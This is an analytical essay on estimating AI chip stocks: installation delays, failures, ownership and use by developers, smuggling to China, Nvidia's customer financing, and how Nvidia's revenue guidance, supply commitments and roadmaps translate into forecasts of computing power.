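After Nvidia books a sale, a server maker often still has to build the chips into servers and ship them to a cloud company, which needs a finished building with enough power and cooling. Epoch AI notes that detailed evidence on these delays is lacking, and assumes they total between 1.5 and 6 months, typically about 3.

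Server assembly is the hardest stage to see from outside. Nvidia estimates how much of its revenue will end up with the biggest cloud companies, and probably credits them with chips that are still at the server maker. A cloud company's estimated purchases for a quarter may therefore include chips it hasn't received.

Installation is easier to study because CoreWeave reports on it to investors. Nvidia first had meaningful B200 revenue in the last quarter of 2024, and CoreWeave offered the chips to customers in February 2025. B300 sales began in the second quarter of 2025, and CoreWeave had B300 racks running in July. By the end of the year, it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwell chips within weeks of getting access to the data centres. Epoch AI therefore shortens the installation delay it assumes for CoreWeave from a full quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks at the end of the year.

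Cloud companies have a strong reason to install chips quickly. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, enough for about 115,000 B300s. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, buying them a quarter early would have tied up $3.5 billion to $4.6 billion in idle hardware.

Technical problems can still delay a whole generation of chips. Many of the first Blackwell racks overheated, which reportedly delayed their use for months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received them. Rubin's rollout seems to have gone better. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia reported that hyperscalers got Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the earlier racks took.

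Shortages of power and buildings may cause longer waits. In *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, Tangermann cites reports that about half of the US data centres due to open were facing delays or cancellation. The chips meant for those sites were not necessarily in storage, since a buyer can send chips to another site or postpone the order, but such delays make announced orders a poor guide to installed capacity. For example, the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would buy 400,000 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 were in place by September 2025, and the site still had not reached 400,000 in April 2026.

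If such a shortage lasted, customers would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install, and vendors' sales would fall. Continued sales growth is therefore some evidence against a severe backlog a few quarters earlier. It is weak evidence about the latest quarter, because buyers may stockpile for a while to secure their supply.

The share of chips that are running depends on growth as well as on the delay:

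share running = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)^(delay in years)

Google's stock of AI chips grew about 3.7-fold during 2025, from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100-equivalents. If installation took one quarter, about 72% of that stock would have been running at the end of the year. Epoch AI, which allows for a range of delays, estimates 69%, or 3.42 million. Its estimate for Meta, whose stock grew more slowly, is 74%.

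Applying a single typical delay to every chip can also mislead. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of an industry that installs a third of its chips immediately and stores the rest for a year, so the median delay is a year. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold annually, a forecaster who applied that delay to every chip would conclude that 40% were running. The true share would be 60%, because a third of the chips delivered in the past year, which make up most of the stock, would also be running.

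### Failures and retirement

Some chips break. Meta's paper on Llama 3, a language model trained on 16,384 H100s in 2024, lists 148 GPU faults and 72 GPU memory failures over 54 days. If each of these had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of these H100s in a year at that rate. The real loss was probably much lower, since a faulty GPU often works again after a restart or repair.

Warranty costs also suggest that permanent failures are uncommon. Nvidia (2026) used $189 million of its warranty reserve in the quarter ending in April 2026. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so hardware that costs $189 million to make would sell for around $760 million, or 1% of that quarter's Data Center revenue. Some of that hardware was not AI chips, and the figure excludes hardware that failed after its warranty expired.

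How long working chips stay in service is more controversial, because it affects cloud companies' profits. A company that spreads the cost of a chip over six years reports half the annual expense of one that spreads it over three. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their earnings by spreading the cost over too many years, arguing that AI chips are useful for only two or three. Nvidia replied that its customers use periods of four to six years because the hardware lasts that long, and that A100s, launched in 2020, were still in heavy use. The cloud companies also disagree with each other. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its own to five and a half.

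CoreWeave's history offers some support to both sides. Epoch AI assumes that the company retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023, but that fleet included many weaker graphics cards. Epoch AI expects no retirements in 2026 because customers still want the older chips.

Even Burry's figures would make only a moderate difference to the current total, as long as sales keep growing quickly. The table shows how much of all the computing power ever sold would be out of service if every chip retired at the same age:

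| Age at retirement | Sales growing 2.5-fold a year | Sales growing 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 years | 16% | 44% |
| 4 years | 3% | 20% |
| 6 years | 0.4% | 9% |

If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, a forecaster would have to account for chip retirement, which Epoch AI's sales totals leave out, and take a side in the dispute.

### Direct and indirect customers

Nvidia's filings show how much of its revenue comes from its biggest customers but don't name them. Two direct customers provided 23% and 16% of revenue in the quarter ending in July 2025. Three provided 21%, 17% and 16% in the April 2026 quarter, and reportedly 14%, 11% and 11% in the October 2026 quarter.

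Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, distributors and system integrators as well as cloud companies, so these may not be cloud companies. A customer with 21% or 23% of revenue could be Microsoft, which Bloomberg's analysts estimated accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue through January 2025. But customers headquartered in Taiwan provided about 20% of revenue in fiscal 2026, and much of that presumably came from Foxconn, which assembles servers for other companies. Nvidia's largest direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue that year, according to *Segment Information* in its annual report.

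The quarterly shares also changed in a way that would be odd for a cloud company. Only one direct customer exceeded 10% in the July 2026 quarter, with 16%. If this was the customer that had 21% in the April quarter, its share of the half-year would have been about 18%, but the highest share that Nvidia reported for the half-year was 16%. The customer with 21% must therefore have fallen below 10% in three months, while Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers rose by 13%. It seems likelier that orders moved from one server maker to another than that one hyperscaler nearly halved its purchases while the others bought more.

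Nvidia also publishes each large customer's share of its accounts receivable (the money customers owe Nvidia). This is easy to confuse with the customer's share of revenue. In April 2026, one direct customer owed 30% of the total receivables.

An indirect customer buys Nvidia's products through one of these direct customers. Nvidia estimates these indirect purchases from order information, product specifications and internal sales data. It almost certainly counts them when it says that hyperscalers provide about half of Data Center revenue, because too much hardware passes through server makers for direct purchases alone to reach that share.

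Nvidia's fiscal 2026 annual report says that an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in exactly those words. The same chip could therefore count towards Foxconn's share as direct customer, Oracle's as indirect customer and OpenAI's as user, so these percentages can't be added together.

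### Where the revenue is and where the chips are

Nvidia used to break down its revenue by customers' billing addresses. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%. Companies were processing their invoices there and sending the chips elsewhere. A forecaster who assigned Singapore 18% of that year's compute revenue would have placed about 650,000 H100s in a country that received few of them. By the July 2025 quarter, Singapore's share of revenue by billing address had reached 22%, and Nvidia told investors that over 99% of the compute revenue billed there was for US-based customers.

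Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. This removes most of the distortion from Singapore but overstates Taiwan's share, because the server makers have their headquarters there. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the Data Center revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. If nearly all of the revenue from Taiwanese customers was for data centres, about 15% of Nvidia's total revenue is listed under Taiwan but came from American and European end customers.

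Even a perfect list of buyers' headquarters would not show where the chips run or who uses them. For example, Oracle, an American company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres that are reportedly in third countries.

For China, Epoch AI starts with the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and assumes that all of them went there. This is nearly right, though Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China. Chinese customers also bought an estimated 10 to 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the US restricted their export in 2022. Altogether, Epoch AI's central estimate is that China acquired 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia through official channels between 2022 and 2025.

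Smugglers may have brought in more than that. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export rules. The evidence includes a 2026 US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, who are alleged to have shipped at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. At roughly the public list price for servers, $35,000 per GPU, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 GPUs. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, also allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

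Smuggling changes how many chips each country has but not the world total, because Nvidia has already booked these sales. China's stock of Nvidia chips is 0.4 million H100-equivalents without smuggling and 0.7 to 2.0 million with it, so the uncertainty about smuggled chips is several times larger than the official total.

Smuggled chips have to be subtracted from the share attributed to other buyers. Epoch AI assumes that the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and Elon Musk's AI company xAI kept the chips Nvidia sold them, and that most diverted chips passed through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Buyers that Epoch AI does not track individually have about a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, or a little over 3 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling would account for between a tenth and a half of that.

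### Dividing Nvidia's sales among owners

Nvidia doesn't name its buyers, so Epoch AI combines imperfect evidence from analysts' estimates, Nvidia's remarks about groups of customers, and the buyers' capital spending.

Epoch AI starts with analysts' estimates of how much each hyperscaler buys from Nvidia. Bloomberg gave each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia chips each bought in 2024, from 485,000 for Microsoft to 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI averages the two and divides the result by 88%, the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from data centres, because hyperscalers are unlikely to buy many gaming cards.

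| Company | Share of Data Center revenue, 2024 | Share used for 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI changed these shares for 2025 to reconcile them with other evidence. Nvidia said in most quarters of 2025 that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its Data Center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which was not a large cloud provider. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had only 37% in the 2024 estimates, and Oracle was too small to make up the difference to half, so Epoch AI raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle.

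In the January 2026 quarter, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" were slightly over 50%, and its finance chief explained that this meant the top five customers. Unlike the previous summer's group, this one included Meta, so the five companies' combined share had fallen even though the reported figure was similar. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of their share to 53% for that quarter.

Microsoft and Meta get most of their AI chips from Nvidia, so their total capital spending is a useful check on estimates of their share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's Data Center revenue was about $200 billion in 2025. If Meta accounted for 11% of that, it would have spent $22 billion with Nvidia, or 31% of its $72 billion in capital spending. On Epoch AI's figures, that would be a lower proportion than the year before, which is hard to believe because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. A 13% share would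 be $26 billion, or 36% of its capital spending.

The check works less well for Amazon and Google, because Amazon spends heavily on warehouses and both companies have large programmes for their own chips. Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's, but Oracle leases its buildings and spends the "vast majority" of its capital budget on equipment, so Epoch AI estimates its share at a bit more than half of Meta's.

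Hyperscalers also get more chips for their money. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a discount *d*, their number of chips per dollar exceeds the market average by this factor:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

A customer table that Nvidia later released, in August 2026, allows a partial check of Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's five shares for 2025 add up to just under 60%, and Nvidia's table shows hyperscalers making up 59% of Data Center revenue in the July 2025 quarter. That is a close match, if Nvidia's group contains the same companies. It supports Epoch AI's total but does not test how that total is divided among the companies. Epoch AI acknowledges that Amazon and Google in particular could have bought less than it estimates, while others bought more.

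The remaining owners are harder to identify. Many are neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 Data Center revenue to "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects that serve another country's national ambitions, but neoclouds own many of these projects too. Tesla disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

For custom chips, Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon through 2025. From 2026, it has to subtract Anthropic's TPUs from Google's total. Broadcom's target for Anthropic that year was one gigawatt, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20% of expected TPU production.

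### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, while Google and Meta own many that their AI laboratories never touch. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately, with a different method for each developer. These are its figures for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
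| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

OpenAI's figure comes from its disclosed power capacity. Epoch AI checked it against a second estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the rental price of chips. The agreement is encouraging because the two calculations have little in common.

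Anthropic's figure has weaker support. It depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an interest in the comparison, and Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. The capacity and spending figures could both be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if its Amazon and Google chips were much cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

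For Google DeepMind, the calculation starts from the 3.42 million H100-equivalents that Google had running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing power served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other:

3.42 million × (50% × 35% + 50% × 57%) = about 1.58 million

Most of the uncertainty comes from the two guesses. Epoch AI says it can't clearly separate DeepMind's work from Google's advertising systems. Meta is hard to assess for the same reason, because the models that choose posts and ads on its social networks may use about half of its chips.

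The five developers' central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running worldwide, depending on the installation delay, which puts the five developers' share at 38 to 51%. The rest served other cloud customers, recommendation systems, smaller developers and Chinese companies.

### Power and satellite images

A data centre's power capacity gives a way to estimate its chips without any sales data. It works best with IT power, the maximum that the servers and network can draw, excluding cooling. The number of chips then depends on how much each one needs, including its share of the rest of the server:

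| Chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100 or H200 | 1,472 watts | 680 |
| B200 | 2,080 watts | 1,220 |
| B300 | 2,258 watts | 1,120 |
| Trainium2 | 871 watts | 750 |

A gigawatt of H100s therefore has about three-fifths of the computing power of a gigawatt of B300s. A forecaster who knows the electrical power but not the type of chip can badly misestimate computing power, and confusing IT power with the power of the whole building adds another error. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, its computing power at the end of 2025 would be just over 1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.74 million.

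CoreWeave provided the first number in the table. It disclosed that its fleet grew by 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. In 2025 it reported only power, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales mix to convert the increase into about 247,000 more GPUs, for a total of 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation. At typical rental prices, with 80% of the chips in use, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion during the year, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

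SpaceX's two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee, held an estimated 200,000 Hopper and 250,000 Blackwell GPUs by about April 2026. At the power levels above, those chips would need about 830 megawatts. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt of capacity at the end of March. If that capacity includes power for cooling, the chip count is plausible.

Satellite images are most useful for dating such projects, though they show buildings and cooling equipment, not the chips inside. SpaceX has not published the exact timetable for Colossus 2, but Epoch AI estimated, using a satellite-based model, that the site still had its initial 110,000 GPUs in January 2026. Epoch AI therefore gives a one-in-three chance that any of the next 110,000 were running at the end of 2025.

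Site-based estimates cover only chips running at known sites, so they should normally be lower than estimates of sales. Epoch AI overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips mostly because it scaled up a site-based estimate.

### Sales that Nvidia helps to finance

Nvidia increasingly invests in the companies that buy or rent its chips. Its filing for the April 2026 quarter shows that its stakes in private companies grew from $22.3 billion to $42.3 billion in three months, mostly through $17.9 billion of net new investment. Nvidia had committed to invest another $27 billion. It had also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of its partners' data-centre rent, in return for rights to buy their shares.

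Nvidia also buys cloud services from companies that buy its chips. As of April 2026, it had committed to spending $30 billion on cloud services over several years, mainly for its own research. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports that Nvidia's combined commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the quarter ending in October.

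Critics worry that some of Nvidia's revenue is money it had invested in its customers. They compare it with Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent customers money to buy its products in the late 1990s and suffered heavily when many of those customers failed. Nvidia rejected the comparison in a November 2025 memo to analysts, arguing that it did not depend on vendor financing for growth, that its investments were a small fraction of revenue, and that the companies it invested in raised most of their money elsewhere.

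The second of those arguments has become weaker, because Nvidia's net investment is no longer small relative to its Data Center revenue. In the April 2026 quarter it was $17.9 billion, or 24% of that revenue. Recipients may spend the money over several years and on other things, so Nvidia did not necessarily pay for 24% of its own sales.

The source of a buyer's money hardly affects the chip count. Nvidia books revenue after delivering the hardware, and a chip runs just as fast if Nvidia helped finance its purchase. If the buyer goes bankrupt, its creditors will probably sell the chips or rent them out. An investment by Nvidia that works as a hidden discount doesn't change the count either, as long as the forecaster divides recorded revenue by the recorded price.

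Financing matters much more for projecting future sales. Customers that can buy chips only with Nvidia's help may stop buying when that help ends, and some of their chips may sit idle if they can't find enough users. If an unusually large share of customers depended on this help, past growth would be a worse guide to the future, even though all the chips counted in past sales exist.

### From chip counts to training runs

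The number of chips a developer has does not show how much computation went into any one of its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of the models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were among the most capable in the world when they were released.

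backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the limit covers the later stages of training too, according to a clarification from Anthropic. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs, halved his guess for the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth to 25,000. He also pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

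If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and they ran at 25 to 40% of their 16-bit peak, together they could do 10²⁶ operations in two and a half to four days. A forecaster who made the fairly cautious assumption that Anthropic would spend 90 days training one model on a tenth of its chips would have estimated 2.3 to 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, at least twice the real figure for most of its models.

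This doesn't show that the chip count is wrong, because developers also use their chips to run experiments, train several models and serve customers. OpenAI, for example, spent about half of its 2025 computing budget on research and development of all kinds. A chip count gives an upper limit on the computing power used in a training run, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that this limit can be far above the actual amount.

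It is less clear how far to revise estimates for other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, though he has no access to their data. If he is right, cutting every developer's training estimates by the same factor would make the estimates for Anthropic's competitors too low.

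## From past sales to forecasts: guidance, orders, supply commitments and roadmaps

Chip companies tell investors a lot about the future, but mostly in dollars, gigawatts or launch dates. A forecaster has to convert these statements into computing power and decide how far to trust them. US law broadly protects companies whose honest forecasts turn out wrong, so a vendor's past accuracy is a better guide to its reliability than its legal exposure.

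### Revenue growth and computing power

A forecast of computing power based on revenue rests on one identity:

growth in computing power sold = growth in revenue × growth in computing power per dollar

Each term is a factor, so 75% growth is 1.75. That is Nvidia's current outlook for fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. The company gave a figure of about 70% in August 2026 and raised it to 75% in November, according to Tom's Hardware. What it means for computing power depends on prices:

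| Price per unit of computing power | Computing power per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Falls as it has since 2023 | × 1.45 | 2.5-fold |
| Stays flat | × 1 | 1.75-fold |
| Rises 15% | × 0.87 | 1.5-fold |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar has bought 49% more performance each year. That estimate is adjusted for inflation but Nvidia's outlook isn't, so with inflation of about 3%, the factor to use is 1.45 instead of 1.49. For the last row, Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* mentions price increases above 15% on some AI servers because of memory costs. If growth continued at these rates for two years, the first row would compound to a factor of 6.4 and the last row to 2.3.

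Until recently, forecasters could assume the top row without much risk. Now two changes have opposite effects. Nvidia's higher prices take effect at the start of fiscal 2028, but its customers will be moving from Blackwell to Rubin, which has a much higher rated speed. Nvidia's figures for revenue per gigawatt, discussed below, give some idea of which change is larger.

The outlook also covers all of Nvidia's revenue, including gaming cards, networking and CPUs. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks and fiscal 2028 has 52, so 75% growth in annual revenue means about 78% growth in average weekly revenue.

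### Quarterly guidance

Guidance is a company's own forecast of its next results. Nvidia gives a figure for total revenue, usually plus or minus 2%. The table compares that figure with actual revenue for eight quarters, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter ending | Guidance | Result | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 37.5 | 39.3 | +4.9% |
| April 2025 | 43.0 | 44.1 | +2.5% |
| July 2025 | 45.0 | 46.7 | +3.9% |
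| October 2025 | 54.0 | 57.0 | +5.6% |
| January 2026 | 65.0 | 68.1 | +4.8% |
| April 2026 | 78.0 | 81.6 | +4.6% |
| July 2026 | 91.0 | 96.2 | +5.7% |
| October 2026 | 108.0 | 115.8 | +7.3% |

Every result was above the top of Nvidia's range, so the stated 2% is not a useful margin of error. A forecaster would do better to add the average difference of about 5% to Nvidia's guidance. For the quarter ending in January 2027, that would turn guidance of $130 billion into a forecast of roughly $136 billion.

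Nvidia came closest to missing its guidance in the April 2025 quarter, when the US government stopped exports of the H20 partway through. Nvidia has since left China out of its guidance for data-centre compute, so lost sales there can no longer cause a miss. The October 2026 result is less firmly documented than the others because it rests, for now, on the earnings release. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) attributes the missed filing to weaknesses in the company's internal controls.

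Guidance covers only a short period ahead. Nvidia gave its October-quarter forecast on 26 August, a month after the quarter had begun. Nvidia's good forecasting record also comes from a period of shortage, when it could sell almost everything it made. In 2022, when demand for gaming cards collapsed, Nvidia forecast $8.1 billion for the July quarter, but its revenue was $6.7 billion, 17% less.

The outlook for fiscal 2028 is much harder to judge because Nvidia had never forecast a full year in advance, as Huang said on its August call. He explained that he wanted customers, suppliers and shareholders to plan around the same number. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* calculated that 70% growth implied revenue of close to $700 billion, compared with analysts' earlier consensus of about $570 billion. Reported revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 plus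 guidance for the fourth comes to $424 billion, so 75% growth would now mean about $741 billion.

Nvidia says supply limits its outlook. In August, customers' own forecasts pointed to 100% growth. When UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri asked for an update in early December, Kress said only that demand was still well above supply, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls*. She also said Nvidia was still working out the effect of new export controls covering Southeast Asia. Some large cloud companies had planned to rent capacity to customers linked to China, though she thought they could find other uses for it.

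The hyperscalers' budgets provide a partial check on this outlook. On the August call, Kress expected the five largest to raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63%. If the half of Nvidia's business that comes from hyperscalers grew at that rate, the other half would have to grow by about 87% for total growth to reach 75%. Huang put that half's current growth at 100% a year, so it wouldn't have to speed up. But the outlook depends on AI companies continuing to find money. Nvidia expects roughly a quarter of its business next year to come from AI labs whose purchases it will support with its own balance sheet.

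### The $500 billion and the $1 trillion

Nvidia also gives investors running totals of the sales it can foresee, which it calls "visibility". In October 2025, Huang announced a total of $500 billion for Blackwell and Rubin. Reports of this figure differ, and whether it proved accurate depends on the version.

Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) described the $500 billion figure as spending over the next 14 months. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), however, Kress defined it as Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, much of which had already come in when she spoke.

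Nvidia's Data Center revenue was about $194 billion in fiscal 2026 and $272 billion in the next three quarters. If Data Center keeps its 93% share of total revenue, the current quarter will add about $121 billion:

$194 billion + $272 billion + $121 billion = $587 billion

Subtracting about $38 billion for January 2027 and $20 billion for Hopper and other older chips leaves around $530 billion. Nvidia is therefore on course to beat the forecast by about 6% under Kress's definition, but it would fall well short under Fortune's, because Data Center revenue over the 14 months will be closer to $420 billion.

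The later figure of $1 trillion, which covers 2025 through 2027, already looks too low. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated on the August call that the 70% outlook implied about $200 billion more. The same arithmetic with 75% growth also gives about $1.2 trillion. Rasgon asked how much of the increase came from higher prices and from newer products such as standalone CPUs. Huang talked about demand instead, so nobody outside Nvidia can say how much of the extra $200 billion represents additional GPUs.

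Both totals include networking and the rest of the system, so neither can be divided by the price of a bare chip.

### AMD's and Intel's forecasts for 2024

Like Nvidia's forecasts, AMD's forecasts of 2024 revenue from its Instinct AI chips proved cautious. In October 2023, AMD expected more than $2 billion. It raised the figure to $3.5 billion in January 2024, $4 billion in April, $4.5 billion in July and $5 billion in October, and the result was just over $5 billion. An estimate based on the first forecast would have been about 60% too low.

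Intel, by contrast, fell short of its forecast. In January 2024, chief executive Pat Gelsinger told investors that the company's "pipeline" for AI accelerators was well above $2 billion. By April, Intel's target for its Gaudi chips was just over $500 million. In October, Gelsinger conceded that Intel would miss that target, and blamed the switch from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that customers found hard to use.

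A pipeline includes sales that a company hopes to make, and less than a quarter of Intel's turned into revenue. When judging any vendor's forecast, it is more useful to ask what limits its sales. Nvidia and AMD had more demand than they could meet, so their forecasts depended mostly on how quickly suppliers could expand, while Intel had chips to sell but too few customers. If Nvidia's customers ever stopped wanting everything it could make, eight good quarters would be little help in predicting the next.

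### Supply commitments

A company that promises to buy components is risking its own money, which makes supply commitments better evidence than optimistic remarks. Nvidia's rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* and Tom's Hardware give the schedule, in billions of dollars:

| Falling due in | As of July 2026 | As of October 2026 |
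|---|---:|---:|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | 92 | 69 |
| Fiscal 2028 | 87 | 203 |
| Fiscal 2029 | 88 | 92 |
| Later years | 12 | 26 |
| Total | 279 | 390 |

Nvidia's supply commitments more than tripled in six months as it signed longer contracts at higher prices, so the increase doesn't mean it is about to make three times as many chips. The company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory agreements, though most of the added money falls in fiscal 2028. Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, said in December that the near-term commitments cover wafers, packaging and memory, while the longer ones help suppliers build capacity for components such as substrates, the boards on which chip packages sit.

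The row for fiscal 2028 is the most informative, because it can be compared with the costs that Nvidia's own outlook implies. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73% that year, so about 27.5% of revenue would go on the cost of what it sells:

$741 billion × 27.5% = $204 billion

Nvidia has committed to buy $203 billion of supply, which is close to the cost of revenue implied by 75% growth. The match is partly coincidence, because cost of revenue also includes items such as warranty repairs, and some of the components will go into products sold a year later. Still, Nvidia appears to have arranged roughly the supply it needs for 75% growth. In August, when it first forecast 70% growth, its commitments for the year covered only about 45% of the implied cost.

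The figures for the rest of fiscal 2027 support the same conclusion. Revenue of $130 billion at a 71 to 72% margin implies costs of about $37 billion, but Nvidia has $69 billion of purchases due. Much of the difference will presumably go into inventory for the following year.

Converting these commitments into a number of chips would require component prices, and memory prices have been rising faster than Nvidia expected. If a supplier charges 50% more for the same memory, the commitment grows by half for the same number of chips. The commitments also show only what Nvidia expects to sell. In 2022, it took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory and related reserves, after overestimating demand.

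### How long a new chip takes to arrive

Roadmaps tell forecasters which chips customers will be buying, and so how much computing power a dollar will buy. Nvidia announces new generations well before it sells many of them:

| Generation | Nvidia presents the chip | First quarter of substantial sales | Gap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Hopper | March 2022 | August–October 2022 | 5–7 months |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 | 8–10 months |
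| Rubin | March 2025 | August–October 2026 | 17–19 months |

The gap for Rubin is longer mainly because Nvidia started publishing its plans further ahead. Nvidia had promised Rubin for the second half of 2026 and began production shipments on schedule, in August. But at Rubin's formal launch in January 2026, Huang had described the platform as already in "full production", so a forecaster who started counting Rubin chips in January would have been two or three quarters early.

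In May 2024, Huang told investors to expect a lot of Blackwell revenue that year. Three months later, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed the mask, the template for printing the chip, because too few of the chips worked. It postponed the main increase in production to the quarter ending in January 2025 and forecast several billion dollars of Blackwell sales for that quarter. Actual sales were $11 billion.

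Nvidia still beat its revenue guidance throughout the delay because customers bought Hoppers instead. The delay therefore hardly shows in revenue, but it reduced the computing power sold, so a forecast of computing power could be wrong even if it used accurate revenue guidance. At Epoch AI's middle prices for 2024, $10 billion would have bought about 670,000 H100-equivalents as B200s, but only 355,000 as H100s.

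Nvidia's short-range forecast for Rubin was much more accurate. In August, Kress expected Rubin to provide about 20% of Data Center revenue in the October quarter, or around $20 billion based on guidance at the time. It brought in nearly that much.

The release dates for the next two generations are unclear. In 2025, Nvidia scheduled Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and its successor, Feynman, for 2028. MarketBeat reports that in December 2026 Kress referred to Rubin Ultra in 2028 and Feynman in 2029. If she meant calendar years, both have been delayed. She may well have meant fiscal years, since fiscal 2028 is mostly calendar 2027 and she said in the same conversation that the roadmap was unchanged. The difference affects forecasts for 2027, so it would be worth waiting for Nvidia to confirm the dates.

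### Revenue per gigawatt

AI companies increasingly announce their plans in gigawatts. To turn these into sales, forecasters use Nvidia's estimates of how much it earns from each gigawatt of data centre, and Nvidia has given two sets:

| Generation | November 2025 call | August 2026 call |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hopper | $20–25 billion | $18 billion |
| Blackwell | about $30 billion | $25 billion |
| Rubin | higher than Blackwell | $40 billion |

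The newer figures are lower for the same hardware, and Nvidia did not explain why. Huang may have been speaking loosely in November, or he may have meant only the power drawn by the computers, while the August figures include cooling and everything else on the site. Including these would lower both numbers by about a fifth, which is roughly how much they fell.

The assumed revenue per gigawatt makes a noticeable difference to the estimates. On the August call, Kress put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That is worth $300 billion at $25 billion per gigawatt, $360 billion at $30 billion, and $480 billion if all of it is Rubin. Of the revenue already reported for the October quarter, the roughly $88 billion of Data Center revenue that did not come from Rubin corresponds to 3.5 gigawatts of Blackwell systems at the newer rate of $25 billion, or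 2.9 at the older rate of $30 billion.

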